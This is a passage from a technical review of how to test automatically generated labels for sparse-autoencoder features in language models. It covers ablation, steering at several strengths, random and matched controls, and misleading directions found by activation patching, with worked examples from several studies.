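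A later result makes the output score look less necessary. *Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". It kept the features whose firing best fitted a tag and, in the full version, also required a minimum output score. With tags from several of the forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Performance fell only modestly when the researchers dropped the output score, which surprised them because the selection then included no causal test. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so clearer wording does not explain the whole improvement.

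The two results are compatible. An output score helps a lot when label quality is mixed, because it removes features that barely affect the output. Researchers who keep only the features that best match a large set of tagged posts may already have removed many of the features with little effect.

But in general, labels that fit activations well are only a weak sign of good steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how well automatic labels predicted each SAE's activations with how well its features steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The team then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next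 token. These features steered about 53% better than those chosen by output score, but among them the correlation between label quality and steering disappeared. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how often individual labels are wrong.

### Removing 405 features one at a time

Removing almost any active feature disturbs the model a little, so a larger error after ablation is not enough to support a label. The damage should fall mainly on the labelled concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in a toy model by dividing the change in the target feature's output by the average change in all the others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) began with a similar ratio for the Pythia family of language models, but dropped it because it becomes very large when the damage elsewhere is close to zero, and one feature had scored 1,644.

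They replaced it with a standardised difference:

S = (ΔL_concept − ΔL_elsewhere) / SE

ΔL is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the feature is removed, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A label counts as supported if S is above 1.96 and the loss on the concept has gone up. Suppose that removing a "London" feature raises the loss by 0.30 where the next word is "London" and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. S is then 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5, so the label counts as supported. If the removal had raised the loss by 0.30 everywhere, S would be zero, even though the model's overall loss would have increased more.

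The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token whose frequency rose most when the feature fired. From each layer, they selected the 150 features most strongly associated with their labels to test on separate text. Of these 600 features, 191 had labels that were too rare in the new text to test. Of those 191, 118 shared the label "send", a fragment of "Townsend" that came from a single article. Another four features had no suitable control, which left 405.

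Each remaining feature had three matched controls, which fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Ablation supported 45% of the labels, compared with 0.5% for the controls. The share of labels supported ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers. A strong association is evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the labels were wrong or unconfirmed on this test. These labels are unusually close to the output because each names a next token. Ablation might support labels that describe topics or styles more or less often.

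The result was reasonably robust to changes in the analysis. A first run gave 46% for the labelled features and 7% for the controls, and the researchers then revised several steps. If they had counted as failures the labels that were too rare to test, the final figure would have been 31%.

Switching a feature on where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the labels. These included 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported, so 70% passed at least one of the two tests. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a likely reason for part of the difference between the tests. When several features produce the same behaviour, the others still produce it after one is removed, so ablation understates that feature's role. Switching a feature on does not have this problem. However, the Pythia researchers did not run matched controls for the second test, so the 65% figure has no baseline like the 0.5%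 for ablation.

They also checked whether their ablation test could detect a real effect. For each label, they used the gradient to find the direction in which a small change most increases the token's score, and removed that direction instead of the feature. In the two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these effects and supported 40% of the feature labels, so missing one real effect in ten would not explain most of the failures. The test could still miss weaker effects more often, since the gradient direction should strongly affect the score.

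This check failed in Pythia-410M, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. Removing the gradient direction often hurt predictions of the labelled token less than other predictions, and in one layer this happened 93% of the time. But the test supported 42% of the feature labels in that same layer, which suggests that the gradient direction was a poor control, not that the test was unable to detect real effects.

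### Why activation data alone are not enough

Guo, Li and Chen argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that activation data do not in general determine an intervention's effect. Ordinary text changes a model's activations only in certain combinations. An intervention can change them in a combination that never occurs in the data, in which case the data contain no information about how the output will respond.

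In one of their examples, an activation consists of two numbers that are equal on every input, and the output depends only on the second. An observer who compares the first number with the output finds a perfect match, and predicts that raising the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1. Changing the first number alone has no effect. If the output had depended on the first number instead, the observer would have seen the same data, but the prediction would have been correct.

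The general argument has the same form. Let F(x) be the model's output, and let z be a direction at right angles to every difference between the observed activations. Now consider a second model with the output

G(x) = F(x) + z · (x − x₀)

where x₀ is one of the observed activations. The extra term is zero on all the data, so F and G look identical. But if an intervention adds u to the activations, its effect under G differs by z · u. Whenever u lies partly outside the observed combinations, z can be chosen to make this difference any size and either sign.

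In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed combinations. This was partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can vary in at most ten independent directions. A larger dataset would cover more directions. Under this argument, activation data can still be a useful guide, as in *Steering LLMs?*, but a close match between a label and a feature's activations cannot guarantee an effect.

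Researchers who have the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient of the output. For an intervention that changes the activations by Δ(x), the predicted effect is

average of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method had ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example afterwards, but the pattern also held in their planned tests on four models. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the output change 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes fitted to activations.

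The probes look worse than chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted zero change for features that fired only on earlier tokens. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. When the team steered features by five times their maximum activation, the effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most of the features that the activation-based method had selected.

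## How should a label be tested by intervention, and how can the test mislead?

A causal test is useful only if some result would count against the label. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relied too heavily on intuition, which had already led to some misleading conclusions. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

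Anthropic treated labels roughly as hypotheses in 2024, when it steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. Its researchers wrote that the automatic labels "may not be entirely accurate" and called their own ideas about what the features stood for "initial hypotheses". The labels described the topic of the text that activated a feature, but not which way amplifying the feature would change the model's output. For example, the label "Gender bias awareness" could suggest that amplifying the feature makes the model less biased. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5 increased a gender bias score by 10%. It also increased an age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age bias. Without a prediction made beforehand, a researcher could have counted either more or less gender bias as support for the label.

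### Write down what would count against the label

Suppose that a feature's top-activating examples all contain words such as "Monday" and "Friday", and that a labelling model has called it "days of the week". The claim that the feature has something to do with days would survive almost any experiment. A more useful claim is that it fires on the names of days in any context, and that the model uses it to name days. That claim makes predictions that can fail:

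| Test | Expected if the label is right | Evidence against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The feature fires on all seven days and their abbreviations | It misses some days, or fires as strongly on months |
| Ablation | The model gets worse at "The day after Monday is" | It gets equally worse at unrelated text |
| Steering | The model names more days where a day would fit | It names months, or the text falls apart |
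| Controls | Other interventions of the same size have less effect on days | They have the same effect |
| New contexts | The effects recur with new prompts | They appear only with the original prompts |

The tester should also choose the prompts, the steering strengths and the smallest effect that counts before looking at any results. Otherwise the tester could easily try many settings and report only the one that fits the label.

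### Inputs that should and should not activate the feature

The test inputs for the label "days of the week" should include near misses, some close in meaning, such as "March" and "weekend", and others close in spelling, such as "sundae" and "Mondrian".

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, show why a test should include words that are spelled like the labelled concept. They repeated Anthropic's basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 of its layers. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead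 of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals". These last two features seem to detect the letters "coff" and "mor", which a tester who used only text about coffee or Morocco would have missed.

The test should also include the same word with and without its usual context. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone, but did fire on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". A "days" feature could likewise depend on the word "on", as one of the GPT-2 XL neurons did.

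It also helps to run the inputs through features with similar labels. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer and chose ten terms to fit each label. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Labels like these may be accurate enough to find a group of related features, but not to choose among them.

### Ablation, one feature at a time and in groups

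Next, the tester sets the feature to zero and checks whether the model gets worse at naming days. If it does not, the feature may still have a real role that redundant features are hiding. *Many Are My Names* adds that the model can also hold the same information at several tokens, so it may recover from one token what the tester removed at another. For example, the model may have already copied the day to a later word by the time the feature fires on "Monday". In a preliminary check, ablating single features rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers had tied to them.

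One response is to suppress several related features together. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* did this in Qwen3-1.7B with three features labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder, steering with negative coefficients instead of setting the features to zero. Suppressing any one of them at a coefficient of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three sometimes made the model keep the form of a recipe but fill it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". Nothing in the three labels suggests an effect on recipes.

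Suppressing three features is also a larger intervention than suppressing one. The combined push was 1.91 times as long, so a single feature at −1,000 is a fairer comparison. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features suppressed and in 1 of 90 with the single feature. They appeared in none of 360 outputs when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size. This suggests that the particular features matter, though the numbers are small and the confidence intervals for the joint and single conditions overlap slightly.

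The result was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. At the same coefficient, suppressing three features broke 20.8% of outputs on unrelated tasks, while suppressing one broke none. When the interventions were matched in size, suppressing the single feature broke 12.5%. With only 24 outputs in each condition, that remaining difference could easily be due to chance. A tester who removes every feature related to days should therefore also remove an equally large set of other features for comparison.

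### Steering at more than one strength

Steering avoids the problem of redundancy, but it can put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Anthropic tried steering factors from −20 to 20 on 29 features and found that, for all of them, accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped sharply outside the range from −5 to 5. Ronge and colleagues point out that good accuracy within that range does not show that a feature has the effect its label suggests, because the feature may be having little effect.

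Their examples show how much the steering strength can matter. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model chose baseball. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and at 2 to tennis. Steering with a feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and did little in late ones.

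These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues say that they could not test a representative sample. They also show one continuation for each setting, generated with a fixed random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer might be a change that any small disturbance could cause. Repeated samples and a comparison with a random direction of the same size would help show whether it is.

*Steering grids* tested the "AI self-disclaimer" label with more samples. The researchers asked Qwen questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted answers containing phrases such as "as an AI". Each column of the table covers 96 answers. A coefficient of 1,000 adds a vector about two-thirds as long as the model's average activation vector on the prompts.

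| Steering coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the feature simply promoted them. At +500, the contemplative voice described earlier replaced many of the disclaimers, but much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A common automatic check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and immediate repetition, flagged none of the 96.

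The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is stronger. Steering a similar feature at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers in the "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of these answers passed the stricter check. So the original label described the feature's effect near its usual strength but missed a second, coherent effect.

How often this happens is unclear. The researchers applied a rule they had fixed in advance to 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but the rule also missed the disclaimer feature itself. They attribute the lack of new cases to Qwen's text, which was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

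To test a feature labeled "days of the week", the tester should try weak and strong steering in both directions and score the quality of the text separately from the number of day names in it. An output that repeats "Monday" fifty times contains many day names, but it is poor evidence that the model uses the feature to name days.

### Comparing with other interventions

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction changes what it writes. *Many Are My Names* tested this in Gemma 3 4B with 50 random directions in each of three layers, scaled to the strengths of real features. A judge model compared steered and unsteered outputs and described any consistent change. In the early, middle and late layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed the study's threshold for an effect. Most of these effects varied from one kind of prompt to another. None of the random directions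 made role-play characters behave like an AI assistant, though some of the real features did.

A visible, repeatable change is therefore weak support for a label. The judge could describe any change it found, and finding some change is easier than finding one the researchers had predicted. In the test for days, the judge should count days without knowing which feature the tester steered.

Random directions can also do a different kind of damage. In *Steering grids*, random pushes that distorted Qwen's activations about as much as the joint suppression produced the meaningless codes in only 6 of 2,400 outputs. But random directions reduced the variety of Qwen's vocabulary by about a third. In Gemma 2, random directions broke 1.7% of outputs on unrelated tasks, compared with 58.3% for three features amplified together.

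A random direction shows what a push of a given size does, but it may miss effects that most real features share. The tester therefore also needs a matched control, as in the Pythia study. For a "days of the week" feature, this could be a months feature that fires about as often and as strongly. If both features make the model write more dates, "calendar terms" may be a better label than "days of the week". If the days feature has no effect, the tester should check that the same test can detect the effect of a direction already known to affect day names.

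### An intervention that succeeds for the wrong reason

Suppose a tester wants to find where the model represents the day of the week. Copying the activation along the right direction from "The day after Monday is" into "The day after Friday is" should change the answer from Saturday to Tuesday. Researchers sometimes find such a direction by automatically searching for one that changes the output as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can find a direction the model does not normally use.

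They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input through. To copy the activation along a direction v of length one from another run h′, the experimenter computes

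h → h + ((h′ − h) · v)v

Let x be 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so that h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Copying along the third unit correctly changes the output to 5. But copying along an equal mix of the first two units changes h to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The first unit differs between the inputs, and copying transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which the network never activates on its own.

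Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John going shopping and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". The team searched for directions that carried the order of the two names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each intervention removed. A result above 100% meant that the model preferred the wrong name on average. They compared the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, with a block of neurons in one layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

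| Activations copied | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the first direction eliminated most of the effect, even though that part cannot affect the block's output. Copying all of the block's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, all three interventions had similar effects, which supports the direction found there. After replacing the block's weights with random numbers, the team still found a direction in the block with a stronger effect.

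In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that these results are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. They also argued that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable check. In the toy network, part of the third unit's direction is also disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, copying along the direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit fails the check even though everyone agrees it carries the input.

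That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length one. If the experimenter rescales it to length one, as the copying formula requires, the output is 5 again. Rescaling the misleading direction also restores its output to 5, so both directions pass the check. Without rescaling, both have a smaller effect. The check therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right that it should not decide the matter alone.

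They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak because copying along the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in their own work on another task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed answers is too strict a measure when several parts of the model contribute to the same task, because one part can shift the model's preference substantially without changing its answer.

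Copying the whole block provides the strongest evidence that the direction is misleading. This test uses only activations that the block produces on real inputs, and it did not move the preference towards the wrong name. The block could still represent the order of the names if two signals inside it cancel out, but anyone who claims that the direction carries this information in normal use would need to show that such signals exist. The same comparison is worth making whenever a researcher has chosen a direction for its effect on the output.

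### Repeat the test and narrow the label

The tester should then repeat the experiments with new prompts and, as with the BERT neurons, with text from several sources. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences whose names, objects, places and wording differed from those used to find the directions. For the label "days", new contexts might include timetables, diaries and other languages. The tester should not assume that a result from one layer holds for a feature with the same label in another. Ronge and colleagues found three features labelled "references to coffee" in different layers that differed in what activated them and in how they affected the output.

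Sometimes a label needs to be replaced rather than narrowed. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature also fired on exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about camera settings. The label "the word 'exposure'" would fit both results better.

Suppose that the "days" feature fires on English day names but not French ones. Suppose also that moderate steering produces more day names after "on" but has no clear effect elsewhere, and that ablation has no effect. The tester could then label the feature "fires on English names of days; moderate amplification promotes them after 'on'; no effect of ablation found". This is less convenient than "days of the week", but it separates what activates the feature from what the feature does.

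The published label should also come with the assumptions behind its causal claims. The tester must assume that the steered activations resemble ones the model reaches by itself to conclude from the steering result that the model normally uses the feature to name days. The tester must also assume that no other feature took over the ablated feature's role to conclude from the ablation result that the model does not need it. Other researchers can then test these assumptions, for example by measuring how strongly the feature fires in ordinary text or by ablating several day-related features together.
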